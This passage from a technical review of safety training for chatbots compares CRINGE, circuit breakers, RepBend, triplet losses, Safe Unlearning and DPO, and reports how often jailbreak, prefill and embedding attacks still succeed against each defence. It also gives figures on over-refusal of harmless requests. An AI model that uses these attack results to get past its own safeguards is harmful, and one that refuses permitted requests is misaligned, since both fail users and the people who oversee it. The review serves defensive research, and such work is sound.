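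If anything, the 98.4 figure looks too high. Both versions of the BlenderBot classifier were trained on BAD, yet they scored only about 80 on new messages from it. The deployment messages must have been unusually clear-cut for the retrained classifier to do so much better on them. Xu and colleagues tested the reward model only on examples where all three annotators agreed, and they may have done the same here.

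Retraining also lowered the score on messages that crowdworkers had written to fool an earlier classifier, from 86.2 to 78.7. Xu and colleagues say that safety on the standard public datasets was unaffected, which is true only of the other three.

### Penalties without a replacement

For the safety tests, the team sorted conversations from the deployment into four levels. At level 0, the old classifier had flagged nothing in the conversation. At levels 1 and 2, it had flagged at least 1% of the messages, and at level 3 at least 5%. The levels also depend on how the reward model had rated BlenderBot 3's original reply, which was good at levels 0 and 1 and bad at levels 2 and 3.

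Level 3 therefore consists of hostile conversations in which BlenderBot 3 had already done badly. Chatbots with similar training will probably do badly in the same conversations, so the scores are much lower than they would be for hostile conversations in general. Every score is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that each level had 500 conversations.

All the models in the next table have 3 billion parameters. The second row shows the model trained with one round of CRINGE on good and bad replies, and each later row adds something to that model. The safety ratings come from the retrained classifier.

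| Training | Good replies | Word overlap | Safe, level 0 | Safe, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| + penalties on unsafe replies | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| + one stock reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| + varied stock replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| + varied stock replies, penalised in safe contexts | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
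| + varied stock replies, penalised in safe contexts, and penalties on unsafe replies | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

General training on good and bad replies did not improve safety, although safety was part of what the reward model had learned to score. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model also responds to many other qualities, and because some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe.

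The team then used the retrained classifier to find unsafe replies in the deployment data and added them as negative examples, again with CRINGE. At level 3, the share of safe replies rose to 64.8%, five points above the starting model but only 0.6 points above the baseline. With 500 conversations, chance could explain even the five-point gain. The share of good replies fell from 90.4% to 71.3%.

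The penalised model too often produced incoherent messages. Xu and colleagues think it had too few good examples of how to respond to a sensitive subject, because the penalties showed it only what not to say. CRINGE promotes alternatives that come from the model itself, so they are little help if the model can't answer a bigot sensibly.

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) suggests how the incoherence may arise. It found that training against malicious sentences made almost every word in them less likely, including the harmless ones. A chatbot that learns to avoid ordinary words whenever a conversation turns hostile will have trouble forming a sentence. But the damage isn't inevitable, since the paper's chatbot behaved as before on ordinary text.

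Training on negative examples alone can work very well if the model already has good alternatives. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers and never rewarding right ones. The model with 4 billion parameters solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, against 93.9% with a standard method that uses both kinds of answers. The researchers explain that the probability taken from wrong answers moves to other plausible answers, so the training refines what a model knows rather than teaching it entirely new behaviour.

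A capable mathematics model often has the right step as its second choice. The small BlenderBot probably had no good second choice in a hostile conversation. It was also trained on replies that came mostly from the much larger deployed chatbot, while the mathematics models learned from their own mistakes. Either difference could explain why the penalties failed.

### The same reply as a good and a bad example

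The team built the successful remedy in stages, starting with baked-in safety, the 2020 method of replacing unsafe replies in the training data with safe ones.

First, the researchers paired every context in which the chatbot had replied unsafely with the same stock reply, which said the subject was sensitive and suggested talking about something else. The chatbot learned to give this reply in hostile conversations, and 99.4% of its replies at level 3 were safe. But it also gave the reply far too often in other conversations, and the share of good replies fell to 39.7%.

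Next, they varied the wording by using software to insert a name or topic from the user's last message into one of several templates. If a user writes that everyone from Portugal is an idiot, the reply might call Portugal a sensitive subject in this context. Safety stayed the same, and the share of good replies recovered to 87.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a single fixed sentence appears so often in the training data that the model doesn't learn to connect it with any particular context.

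Kim and Kim (2026) found something similar in newer models in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to harmful requests by explaining the danger. When the training explanations named the specific request, the model answered 75% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, compared with 63% when the explanations were generic.

Even varied stock replies turned up too often in harmless conversations, so the final stage used them as negative examples there. If another user asks for a good beach in Portugal, CRINGE penalises suggesting a change of subject. The topic and the stock reply are the same in both cases, so the model has to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. This last stage brought the share of good replies back to 90.4%, with 99.6% of replies safe at level 3.

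The most useful negative examples in the study were safe replies given in the wrong context. They made the chatbot less evasive, while the positive examples supplied nearly all of the safety. When the team also penalised unsafe replies, safety at level 3 rose from 99.6% to 99.8%, probably a difference of one reply in 500, and the share of good replies fell to 88.8%. Xu and colleagues count this as a slight improvement, but it is too small to distinguish from chance. The result also doesn't show that the penalties were useless, because safety had almost no room to improve.

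A later experiment also found that most of the improvement came from training on safe replies, though penalizing harmful answers helped slightly. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B against attackers who write the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time against the original model, 7.1% after training on safe replies, and 5.5% after training that also penalized harmful answers.

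Meta's researchers have since tried pairing each bad reply with a better one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used conversations in which people had complained about an answer or asked for changes. A model rewrote the answer using this feedback, and DPO then trained it to prefer the new version. This worked better than training on the rewritten answers alone, which suggests that the rejected answers were useful when paired with a replacement. The tests covered personalisation, following instructions and reasoning, but not abuse.

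### How much the safety scores prove

The near-perfect safety scores for BlenderBot 3x are partly circular, because the same retrained classifier selected the unsafe contexts that got stock replies and then scored the results. When people judged the adversarial conversations, the 2020 chatbots with baked-in safety reached at most 78.3%.

The test conversations also came from real users of the same deployment that supplied the training data. The test therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to handle abuse from its own users, which is useful to a developer who keeps collecting data, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would handle a different group of users.

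The study also can't show whether contrastive training works better than a filter, because a filter built on the retrained classifier would have scored 100% if that same classifier did the scoring. The team kept a filter as a second safeguard.

Crowdworkers rated the full 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x only in safe contexts. After three rounds of CRINGE, they rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The description of its training doesn't mention stock replies, so the remedy seems to have been tested only on the small model.

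In the public deployment, users marked 0.07% of the new chatbot's replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% of the old one's. The comparison covered 957 conversations, so if these were about as long as the earlier ones, the percentages represent only a dozen or so replies. Both chatbots also ran with the retrained filter, so the ratings don't show how either would have behaved without it.

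## Separating harmful from harmless requests inside the model

When researchers penalised the small BlenderBot's unsafe replies, the penalty acted on one word at a time, and most of those words were harmless. In 2024, several groups began to train on a model's internal states instead. People can word a harmful request in thousands of ways, but a model may process most of them similarly. If so, changing its internal response to a few wordings should also change its response to others that were not in its training data.

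These studies deal mostly with dangerous requests and less with insults. Their typical unseen context is a jailbreak, a harmful request that someone has disguised or altered to get past a model's safety training. The models were all small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

### From words to representations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, based on that token and the text before it. This list, which typically has several thousand numbers, is the token's representation at that layer. It can be treated as a point in space, and texts with similar meanings often have nearby points.

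The replies "Yeah, they all are" and "You're not wrong" share no words, so penalizing the first does little to prevent the second. But if the model represents both as agreement with a bigot, changing that representation should affect both.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. If so, developers would need examples of harmful outputs, but not of every way to elicit them. The paper's method, circuit breakers, trains a model until harmful text produces a representation unrelated to the original one. After this training, a model that starts to give a harmful answer tends to lapse into gibberish.

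*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepBend, which also pushes harmful representations away from their old positions, but draws them together so that the model refuses consistently. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both methods are close to special cases of a more general method that uses a triplet loss.

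### The triplet loss

The triplet loss was originally a tool for face recognition. It compares a photograph, the anchor $a$, with another photograph of the same person, the positive $p$, and one of somebody else, the negative $n$. If $d$ measures the distance between two representations, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr)$$

The triplet loss reaches zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin $m$. CLICK's loss has the same form but uses the probabilities of whole replies instead of distances.

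Simko and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference. Let $u$ be the representation of a harmful example (a request with its answer) in the frozen copy and $u'$ its representation in the model under training. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the same for a harmless example, and $\bar u'$ the average of the new harmful representations in the current batch. The harmful and benign losses are

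$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(u', \bar u') - d(u', u) + m_u\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{benign}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(s', s) - d(s', \bar u') + m_s\bigr)$$

In the harmful loss, the first distance draws harmful examples together, which should lead to uniform replies such as refusals. The second distance pushes each example away from its old position, where the model could answer it. In the benign loss, the first distance keeps harmless examples where they were, so the model stays useful, and the second keeps them away from the harmful group. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses and a third term, which keeps the model's word predictions on harmless text close to the originals.

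To get circuit breakers, we drop $d(u', \bar u')$ and $d(s', \bar u')$, set $m_s$ to 0 and $m_u$ to 1, and measure $d(u', u)$ as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two representations. The harmful loss becomes

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \cos(u', u)\bigr)$$

The circuit breaker loss on harmful examples is zero once the new representation is at a right angle to the old one. Circuit breakers therefore have no term that groups harmful examples together or keeps them away from harmless ones.

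RepBend groups harmful examples, but it also lacks the term that keeps harmless examples away from them. It pushes harmful representations away with no margin, which amounts to making $m_u$ infinite. Training can then keep lowering the loss by moving them farther away, a problem LOT solved by bounding the distance. Simko and colleagues note that developers have to choose carefully when to stop training RepBend.

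A two-dimensional example shows what the extra terms do. Suppose the original model places a harmless request at (5, 0) and two harmful ones at (4, 3) and (3, 4). We use Euclidean distance, set $m_u = 4$ and $m_s = 6$, and keep the harmless request fixed. Each loss in the table is averaged over either the harmful or the harmless examples.

| New positions of the harmful requests | Circuit-breaker loss | Harmful triplet loss | Benign triplet loss |
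|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) and (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 4.71 | 2.19 |
| (−3, 4) and (4, −3), turned opposite ways | 0 | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| (3, −4) and (4, −3), both turned clockwise | 0 | 0 | 2.19 |
| (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), both turned anticlockwise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the average harmful position is (3.5, 3.5). Each harmful request is 0.71 from it and has not moved from its old position, so the harmful loss is 0.71 − 0 + 4 = 4.71. The harmless request is 3.81 from the average, so its loss is 0 − 3.81 + 6 = 2.19.

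Any quarter turn brings the circuit-breaker loss to zero. But if both harmful requests turn clockwise, they end up exactly as close to the harmless request as they started, and the benign loss is still 2.19. Only the anticlockwise turn groups the harmful requests, moves them away from their old positions and keeps them far from the harmless one.

### Hard negatives

Most chatbots already refuse plain harmful requests, so the representation of such a request may show how the model refuses. Developers need to know what happens when it complies. Zou and colleagues therefore removed many of the requests from the training data and kept only the harmful answers.

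Simko and colleagues also trained a version of their defence with hard negatives, which are harmful examples whose representations closely resemble those of harmless ones. They created these during training by disturbing the model's internal states until it gave harmful answers, and used them for 30% of the harmful representations. Like the second round of CRINGE, this method looks for mistakes that the current model still makes.

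### Results on new attacks

The training set contained 10,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a collection of general dialogues, and 10,000 harmful examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which include many written jailbreaks. The test requests came from another dataset, HarmBench. Two automated attacks altered the text of the requests. A third, an embedding attack, altered the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights.

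The training set included none of these attacks, although the version with hard negatives was trained on similar internal disturbances. The test therefore covers new attacks and a new dataset, but probably not new kinds of harm, since the training examples included many kinds.

The table gives success rates against Llama 3 8B for the stronger text attack (80 requests) and the embedding attack (41 requests). The researchers ran the embedding attack six times per request, with different settings, and counted the best result. HarmBench's classifier labels each answer harmful or harmless. StrongREJECT, the second judge, scores how harmful the answer is, and the researchers counted scores above half the maximum as successes.

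| Defence | Text attack, HarmBench | Text attack, StrongREJECT | Embedding attack, HarmBench | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

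The triplet loss did best, but how much better depends on the judge. Simko and colleagues report that the HarmBench classifier often labels an answer harmful because of its first few words, even if the rest is nonsense. This matters because these defences often produce nonsense. The paper's abstract combines results from both judges and both versions of the method. The drop from 29% to 5% on embedding attacks comes from StrongREJECT and the version with hard negatives, while the drop from 14% to 0% on the text attack comes from HarmBench and the version without them.

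As scored by StrongREJECT, one text attack succeeded three times in 80 against circuit breakers and never against the triplet loss, a difference that could be due to chance. The other succeeded in under 3% of cases against circuit breakers and RepBend, and never against the triplet loss.

The results were also weaker on a second model, Mistral 7B. Under StrongREJECT scoring, the embedding attack succeeded on 34.1% of requests with the triplet loss and 41.5% with circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. Under HarmBench scoring, the attack succeeded more often with the triplet loss (97.6%) than with circuit breakers (85.4%).

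The embedding attack succeeded on five of 41 requests with the full loss, and on three when the researchers removed the term that keeps harmless examples away from harmful ones. That term, which both earlier methods lack, therefore made no clear difference to safety. The term that groups the harmful examples together seems to have helped more, since the attack succeeded on nine requests when the researchers removed both terms.

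The triplet loss barely reduced general ability. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 74.3%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 64%. But Simko and colleagues didn't test whether the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and they warn that it may produce gibberish if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

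One experiment tested whether the defences had a similar effect on altered versions of a request. The researchers took 159 harmful requests and answers, translated them into five languages and randomly capitalised letters. For each request, they found the altered version whose representation the defence had moved least, and compared that movement with the original's. The average ratio was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet loss, where 1 would mean that the defence moved both equally far. This gives some support to the idea that different wordings share a representation, though a moved representation doesn't guarantee a safe reply.

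### Circuit breakers against a classifier with the same training data

Zou and colleagues made one of the few fair comparisons between changing a chatbot and filtering its output. They trained small classifiers on the same harmful and harmless examples used for the circuit breakers, which change the chatbot itself. The classifiers monitored the original chatbot's internal representations as it wrote, and a refusal replaced the answer if they flagged any word. The researchers set the classifiers' threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of ordinary requests, 3–4% for Mistral and 6.2% for Llama.

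The table gives average success rates for plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack, none of which the training had targeted.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear classifier | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as classifier | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Changing the chatbot worked better on average, which supports the claim that training generalises better than filtering. But a tiny classifier also achieved most of the improvement over the undefended models, and on Mistral the neural network classifier beat circuit breakers on two of the four attacks. The test may also have favoured the classifiers, since the attackers didn't know about them or try to fool them.

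These classifiers read the chatbot's internal states, and their success suggests that those states carry much of the useful information. An ordinary outside filter reads only text, and may generalise better or worse. Zou and colleagues also point out that developers can use both methods together.

In the wider test, which covered plain requests and nine attacks, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama. A version of Mistral trained against one particular attack averaged 31.7%, and it resisted that attack much better than most others. How well circuit breakers protected against a new kind of harm depended largely on how similar it was to the harms in training.

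### What happened when others tested the defences

The early results for embedding attacks look far too optimistic. The next table compares the success rates that each defence's developers reported for Llama 3 8B with those that Simko and colleagues measured on the public versions of circuit breakers and RepBend. All the figures come from the HarmBench judge.

| Defence | Developers' own test | Simko and colleagues, one try | Simko and colleagues, best of six tries |
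|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 9.6% | 27–54% | 90% |
| RepBend | 3.3% | 2–37% | 73% |

The range in the middle column shows how much the result depends on the attacker's settings. RepBend scored better than circuit breakers on StrongREJECT with one setting and much worse with another, so a test with a single setting can make a weak defence look strong.

Unlike Simko and colleagues, Schwinn (2024) had no rival method to promote. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* reports 100% success against circuit breakers after a few simple changes to the embedding attack. People who can only type messages to a chatbot can't use embedding attacks, so these failures matter most for models whose weights anyone can download. The failures show that the harmful abilities are still in the model, but not that circuit breakers fail on unfamiliar text.

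In the re-test, RepBend also did damage that its paper had not reported, cutting Llama's score on the mathematics problems from 75.4% to 49.1% and on a test of truthful writing from 46.4% to 2.1%. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported an average loss of only about one point across eight tests, including the same mathematics test. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. RepBend did no such damage to Mistral's mathematics score.

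Yousefpour and colleagues found that the public circuit-breaker version of Llama answered only 52.4% of a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 92.0% for the original model. Their own retrained version answered 89.2%, so the problem probably comes from the training data or settings more than from the method.

Tests comparing RepBend with negative preference optimization (NPO) also show when it helps to work on representations. NPO lowers the probability of harmful answers without setting any target for the representations. The first two columns of figures in the table show average success rates for attacks on Llama 3 8B.

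| Method | Text attacks without access to the model | Attacks with access to the model | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1.1% | 26.5% | 43.2% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 2.9% | 18.0% | 89.2% |
| RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 89.2% |

The output-based method was at least as safe as the others against attackers who could only send text. Four of the five text benchmarks came from sources absent from training, so this result is evidence about unfamiliar contexts. NPO's low attack success rate is less impressive because the model also refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The main advantages of working on representations were less over-refusal and more resistance to attackers with access to the model.

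### Measuring distance by meaning

The loss that Lu and colleagues used to push a model away from the meanings of harmful words is another way to get more out of each negative example. Its squared distance is a stand-in for the Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{x,y} \gamma(x,y)\, d(x,y)$$

Here $\gamma(x,y)$ is the amount of probability moved from word $x$ to word $y$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between their meanings, measured from their embeddings. In training, $P$ puts all its probability on the next word of a harmful answer, so the distance between the two distributions is the average distance between that word and the words the chatbot might use.

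Suppose the harmful word is "Yeah", and the chatbot gives "Yeah" a probability of 0.6, "Yes" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.1. If "Yes" is 0.1 away from "Yeah" and "Sorry" is 0.9 away, the Earth Mover's Distance is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.12. Moving 0.5 of probability from "Yeah" to "Yes" raises the distance to 0.17, while moving it to "Sorry" raises the distance to 0.57.

The exact distance can take a lot of computation for general distributions, so Lu and colleagues proved a lower bound on it and trained to raise that bound instead. The distance is always at least as large as the bound, so raising the bound raises the distance's guaranteed minimum.

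They also compared the loss with two alternatives while reducing the number of toxic prompts in training. One penalised the probability of the whole harmful answer, and the other used the same prompts but trained on safe replies from a commercial model, with no negative examples. All three methods also used 20,000 ordinary instructions for training. The table shows how many of Llama 7B's replies to the same 518 held-out prompts were harmful.

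| Toxic prompts in training | Safe replies | Simple penalty | Earth Mover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |

With 100 examples, training with the Earth Mover's loss left 5 harmful replies, compared with 80 after training on safe replies. Results for Llama 13B were similar, at 6 and 75. The researchers explain that the loss also penalises words close in meaning to those in the harmful answer, so each example discourages a wider range of wording. Results from the simple penalty support this explanation, because it used the same negative examples but, with only 100 of them, did not do much better than training on safe replies.

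Most of the advantage over safe replies came from one dataset of hateful prompts, which produced 70 of the 80 harmful replies. This makes the result especially relevant to toxic conversation, but heavily dependent on one test. OpenAI's moderation classifier selected the harmful training answers and probably also counted the harmful replies, which would favour both methods that learned from negative examples.

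The loss did not reduce the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, but it increased over-refusal as safety improved, by about as much as training on safe replies did. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data did not fix this.

### Safe Unlearning and its 20 questions

In *Safe Unlearning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with weak safeguards, on 20 plain harmful questions, with harmful answers to unlearn and refusals to imitate. They then tested it on harmful questions from another dataset, disguised with 20 jailbreak templates not used in training. The share of unsafe answers fell from 82.6% to 7.7%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers had used about 100,000 safety examples, gave unsafe answers 21.9% of the time, even with an added instruction to be safe.

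The number 20 refers only to the questions. The main experiments used 100 questions, each paired with one refusal and five varied harmful answers from a model without safeguards. The training data also included 500 harmless requests with good answers, but no jailbreak templates.

The method works on output probabilities and combines three losses. Two are ordinary imitation losses, for the refusals and for the answers to harmless requests. The third is essentially the NPO penalty on a harmful answer $y^-$ to a question $x$:

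$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The penalty weakens as the answer becomes less likely, which avoids the collapse that comes from lowering a probability without limit. If $\beta = 1$, the weight on lowering the answer's probability starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was.

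The researchers also trained a version without the penalty on the same questions, refusals and harmless requests. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the negative examples. The table shows Vicuna's results after training on 100 questions. The first two columns of figures show unsafe answers to 100 questions from a dataset not used in training.

| Training | Plain questions | Disguised questions | Harmless look-alikes refused |
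|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 7.0% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| Refusals only | 1.0% | 68.6% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 0% | 11.9% | 37.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 4.4% | 24.0% |

Training on refusals alone was enough for new questions asked plainly, but adding negative examples greatly reduced unsafe answers when the questions came in an unfamiliar disguise. On Mistral 7B, the rate of unsafe answers to disguised questions fell from 79.8% to 38.5% with refusals only and to 6.9% with Safe Unlearning. A second set of 217 new questions gave similar results on both models. This is much stronger evidence for negative examples than the same-source tests on BlenderBot, because the comparison changes only the penalty and the test uses new questions and new disguises.

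Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, disguising a question greatly changes how the model represents it, so a chatbot trained to refuse plain questions may not refuse the disguised version. The harmful answer stays much the same, however, and unlearning acts on the answer. Second, harmful answers to different questions resemble one another because they share steps, such as using a disguise or a fake ID, and openings, such as "Here are a few methods". When the researchers plotted the model's representations in two dimensions, harmful answers formed a cluster separate from harmless ones.

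The probabilities of individual words fit this explanation. In a harmful answer to a question absent from training, the probability of "Here" at the start of such an opening fell from 0.42 to about one in a hundred billion. In an answer about unusual Christmas traditions, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. The model had learned to avoid the opening in harmful contexts without losing it elsewhere. This also suggests that part of the effect comes from blocking the start of a harmful answer, which the model may still know how to finish. A cluster in a plot can't show how much of the effect comes from this blocking.

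Someone who tries many versions of a question also succeeds more often than the averages indicate. When each question in the first set of new questions was asked plainly and in 20 disguises, at least one version drew an unsafe answer for 45% of the questions on Vicuna and 70% on Mistral. The researchers say that many of these answers only expressed agreement and gave no harmful details. Such answers are less useful to a criminal, but agreeing with a hateful remark is already harmful.

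*JPU* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, re-tested Safe Unlearning against several other kinds of jailbreak and measured attack success rates from 0.58% to 15.65%. These low rates broadly support the original result, but they only partly test how Safe Unlearning handles new questions, because one of the test datasets, AdvBench, was also the source of its training questions.

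## Training on one harm or one language and testing on another

Safe Unlearning still worked on new questions disguised in new ways, but its training questions probably covered most of the kinds of harm in the test. A stricter test leaves a whole kind of harm, or every language but one, out of the safety training. Few studies do this, and one of the clearest used no negative examples, so it can serve as a baseline for studies that did.

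### Safe replies to one kind of harm

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B only to follow ordinary instructions. This source model had practically no safeguards and gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each, made up of 500 ordinary instructions and 500 harmful requests with safe replies. The harmful requests covered many categories for the broad copies and only one, either harassment or illegal acts, for the narrow copies.

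A larger model wrote the safe replies. It took the source model's harmful answer and, over several rounds, criticised it against a constitution (a list of ten principles) and rewrote it. The team wrote four constitutions, based on the consequences of acts, duties that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), the virtues of a good character, and the model's subordination to humans. When the request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the larger model refused under all four constitutions but gave different reasons under each.

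Harmful requests often fit several categories, so two AI judges checked 700 candidates for each narrow set. They flagged two harassment requests with chemical or biological content, which the team removed. They found no misinformation among the requests about illegal acts. Chemical and biological harms were therefore new to the harassment-only copies, and misinformation was new to the illegal-only copies. The team didn't filter out the other categories in this way.

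This table gives the share of harmful answers across all 240 requests.

| Constitution | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The next table covers the two held-out categories, with the broad copies for comparison.

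| Constitution | Chemical and biological: broad | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: broad | Misinformation: illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 97.6% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Virtuous | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

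On average across the constitutions, training a model to answer harassment requests safely cut harmful answers about chemical and biological agents from 98% to 39%. Training on illegal acts cut harmful answers about misinformation from 91% to 20%. Broad training, which included the tested categories, cut these rates to 10% and 9%. Narrow training achieved about two-thirds of broad training's improvement in the first case and 86% in the second.

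Training models only to imitate good replies, an approach called "baked-in safety" in the BlenderBot experiments, also made them safer on harms the training had not covered. So if contrastive training reduces harm in a new category, that alone doesn't show that the negative examples helped.

Transfer weakened as requests became less like harassment. The harassment-only copies gave harmful answers to 6% of harassment requests on average, 16% of requests about illegal acts, 27% about misinformation, 33% about cybercrime and 39% about chemical and biological agents. This ordering makes sense, because a request for a recipe or a piece of code has little in common with a request to torment someone.

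The opposite direction is more relevant to toxic conversation. The illegal-only copies gave harmful answers to between 0% and 20% of harassment requests, depending on the constitution, compared with 85.7% for the source model. This is encouraging, but the test included only 21 requests, and some of the training requests may also have involved harassment.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had no part in writing the training replies, so circular judging is less of a concern here than in the BlenderBot studies. The evidence for differences between the constitutions is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop, because there were only 42 chemical and biological requests and 54 misinformation requests, and each copy seems to come from a single training run.

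### Transfer or blanket refusal?

Del Pinal and colleagues counted every refusal as safe and didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so their results can't rule out over-refusal.

Over-refusal can easily be mistaken for transfer. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse one kind of request, for political manipulation and propaganda. The average share of unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, which looks like almost perfect transfer. But the model's refusal rate also rose from 2% to 74% on the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to sound dangerous. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a model trained only on refusals for a single category refused nearly every harmless prompt as well.

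The narrow Mistral copies are unlikely to be that bad, because half of their training examples were ordinary instructions. They also gave a clear opinion on most of the ethical statements in another test. But we can't tell from this how they would treat a harmless question about pesticides, and some of the measured transfer is probably over-refusal.

The problem can be reduced without negative examples. In one comparison by López-Ávila and colleagues, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the training data's helpful answers to harmless requests came from the target model instead of an outside source. The team also wrote pairs of political requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. Training on these pairs cut refusals of the harmless requests in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

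### Direct preference optimization

Several of the experiments described so far used DPO. Each training example consists of a message $x$, a better reply $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give the loss as

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

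averaged over all the pairs. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the training began. Each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become since then, and the bracket compares the two changes. The strength $\beta$ and the logistic function $\sigma$ work as in the Safe Unlearning penalty.

Suppose that, after the remark about the new colleague, the reference model gives a civil reply a probability of 0.001 and "Yeah, they all are" a probability of 0.004. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. The toxic reply is four times as likely, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how much the replies' probabilities have changed from the reference model's.

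Suppose training doubles the probability of the civil reply and halves that of the toxic one. The fractions become 2 and 0.5, and the bracket becomes $\log 4$, about 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.63. To reach 0.22 at that setting, training would have to raise the ratio of the civil reply's probability to the toxic one's by a factor of about a million.

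As in CRINGE, each training step pushes the better option up and the worse one down with equal force, but here the options are whole replies. The force weakens as the gap between them widens. Without the term for the better reply, the formula becomes the penalty that Safe Unlearning uses. Because the formula depends only on the gap, the better reply can also become less likely, as long as the worse one falls further.

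### English pairs, 17 languages

A chatbot trained to avoid insults in English might still produce them in Spanish. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested the models on toxic prompts in 17 languages. Each model generated 25 continuations for each prompt, each 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scored them for toxicity. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages, along with perplexity.

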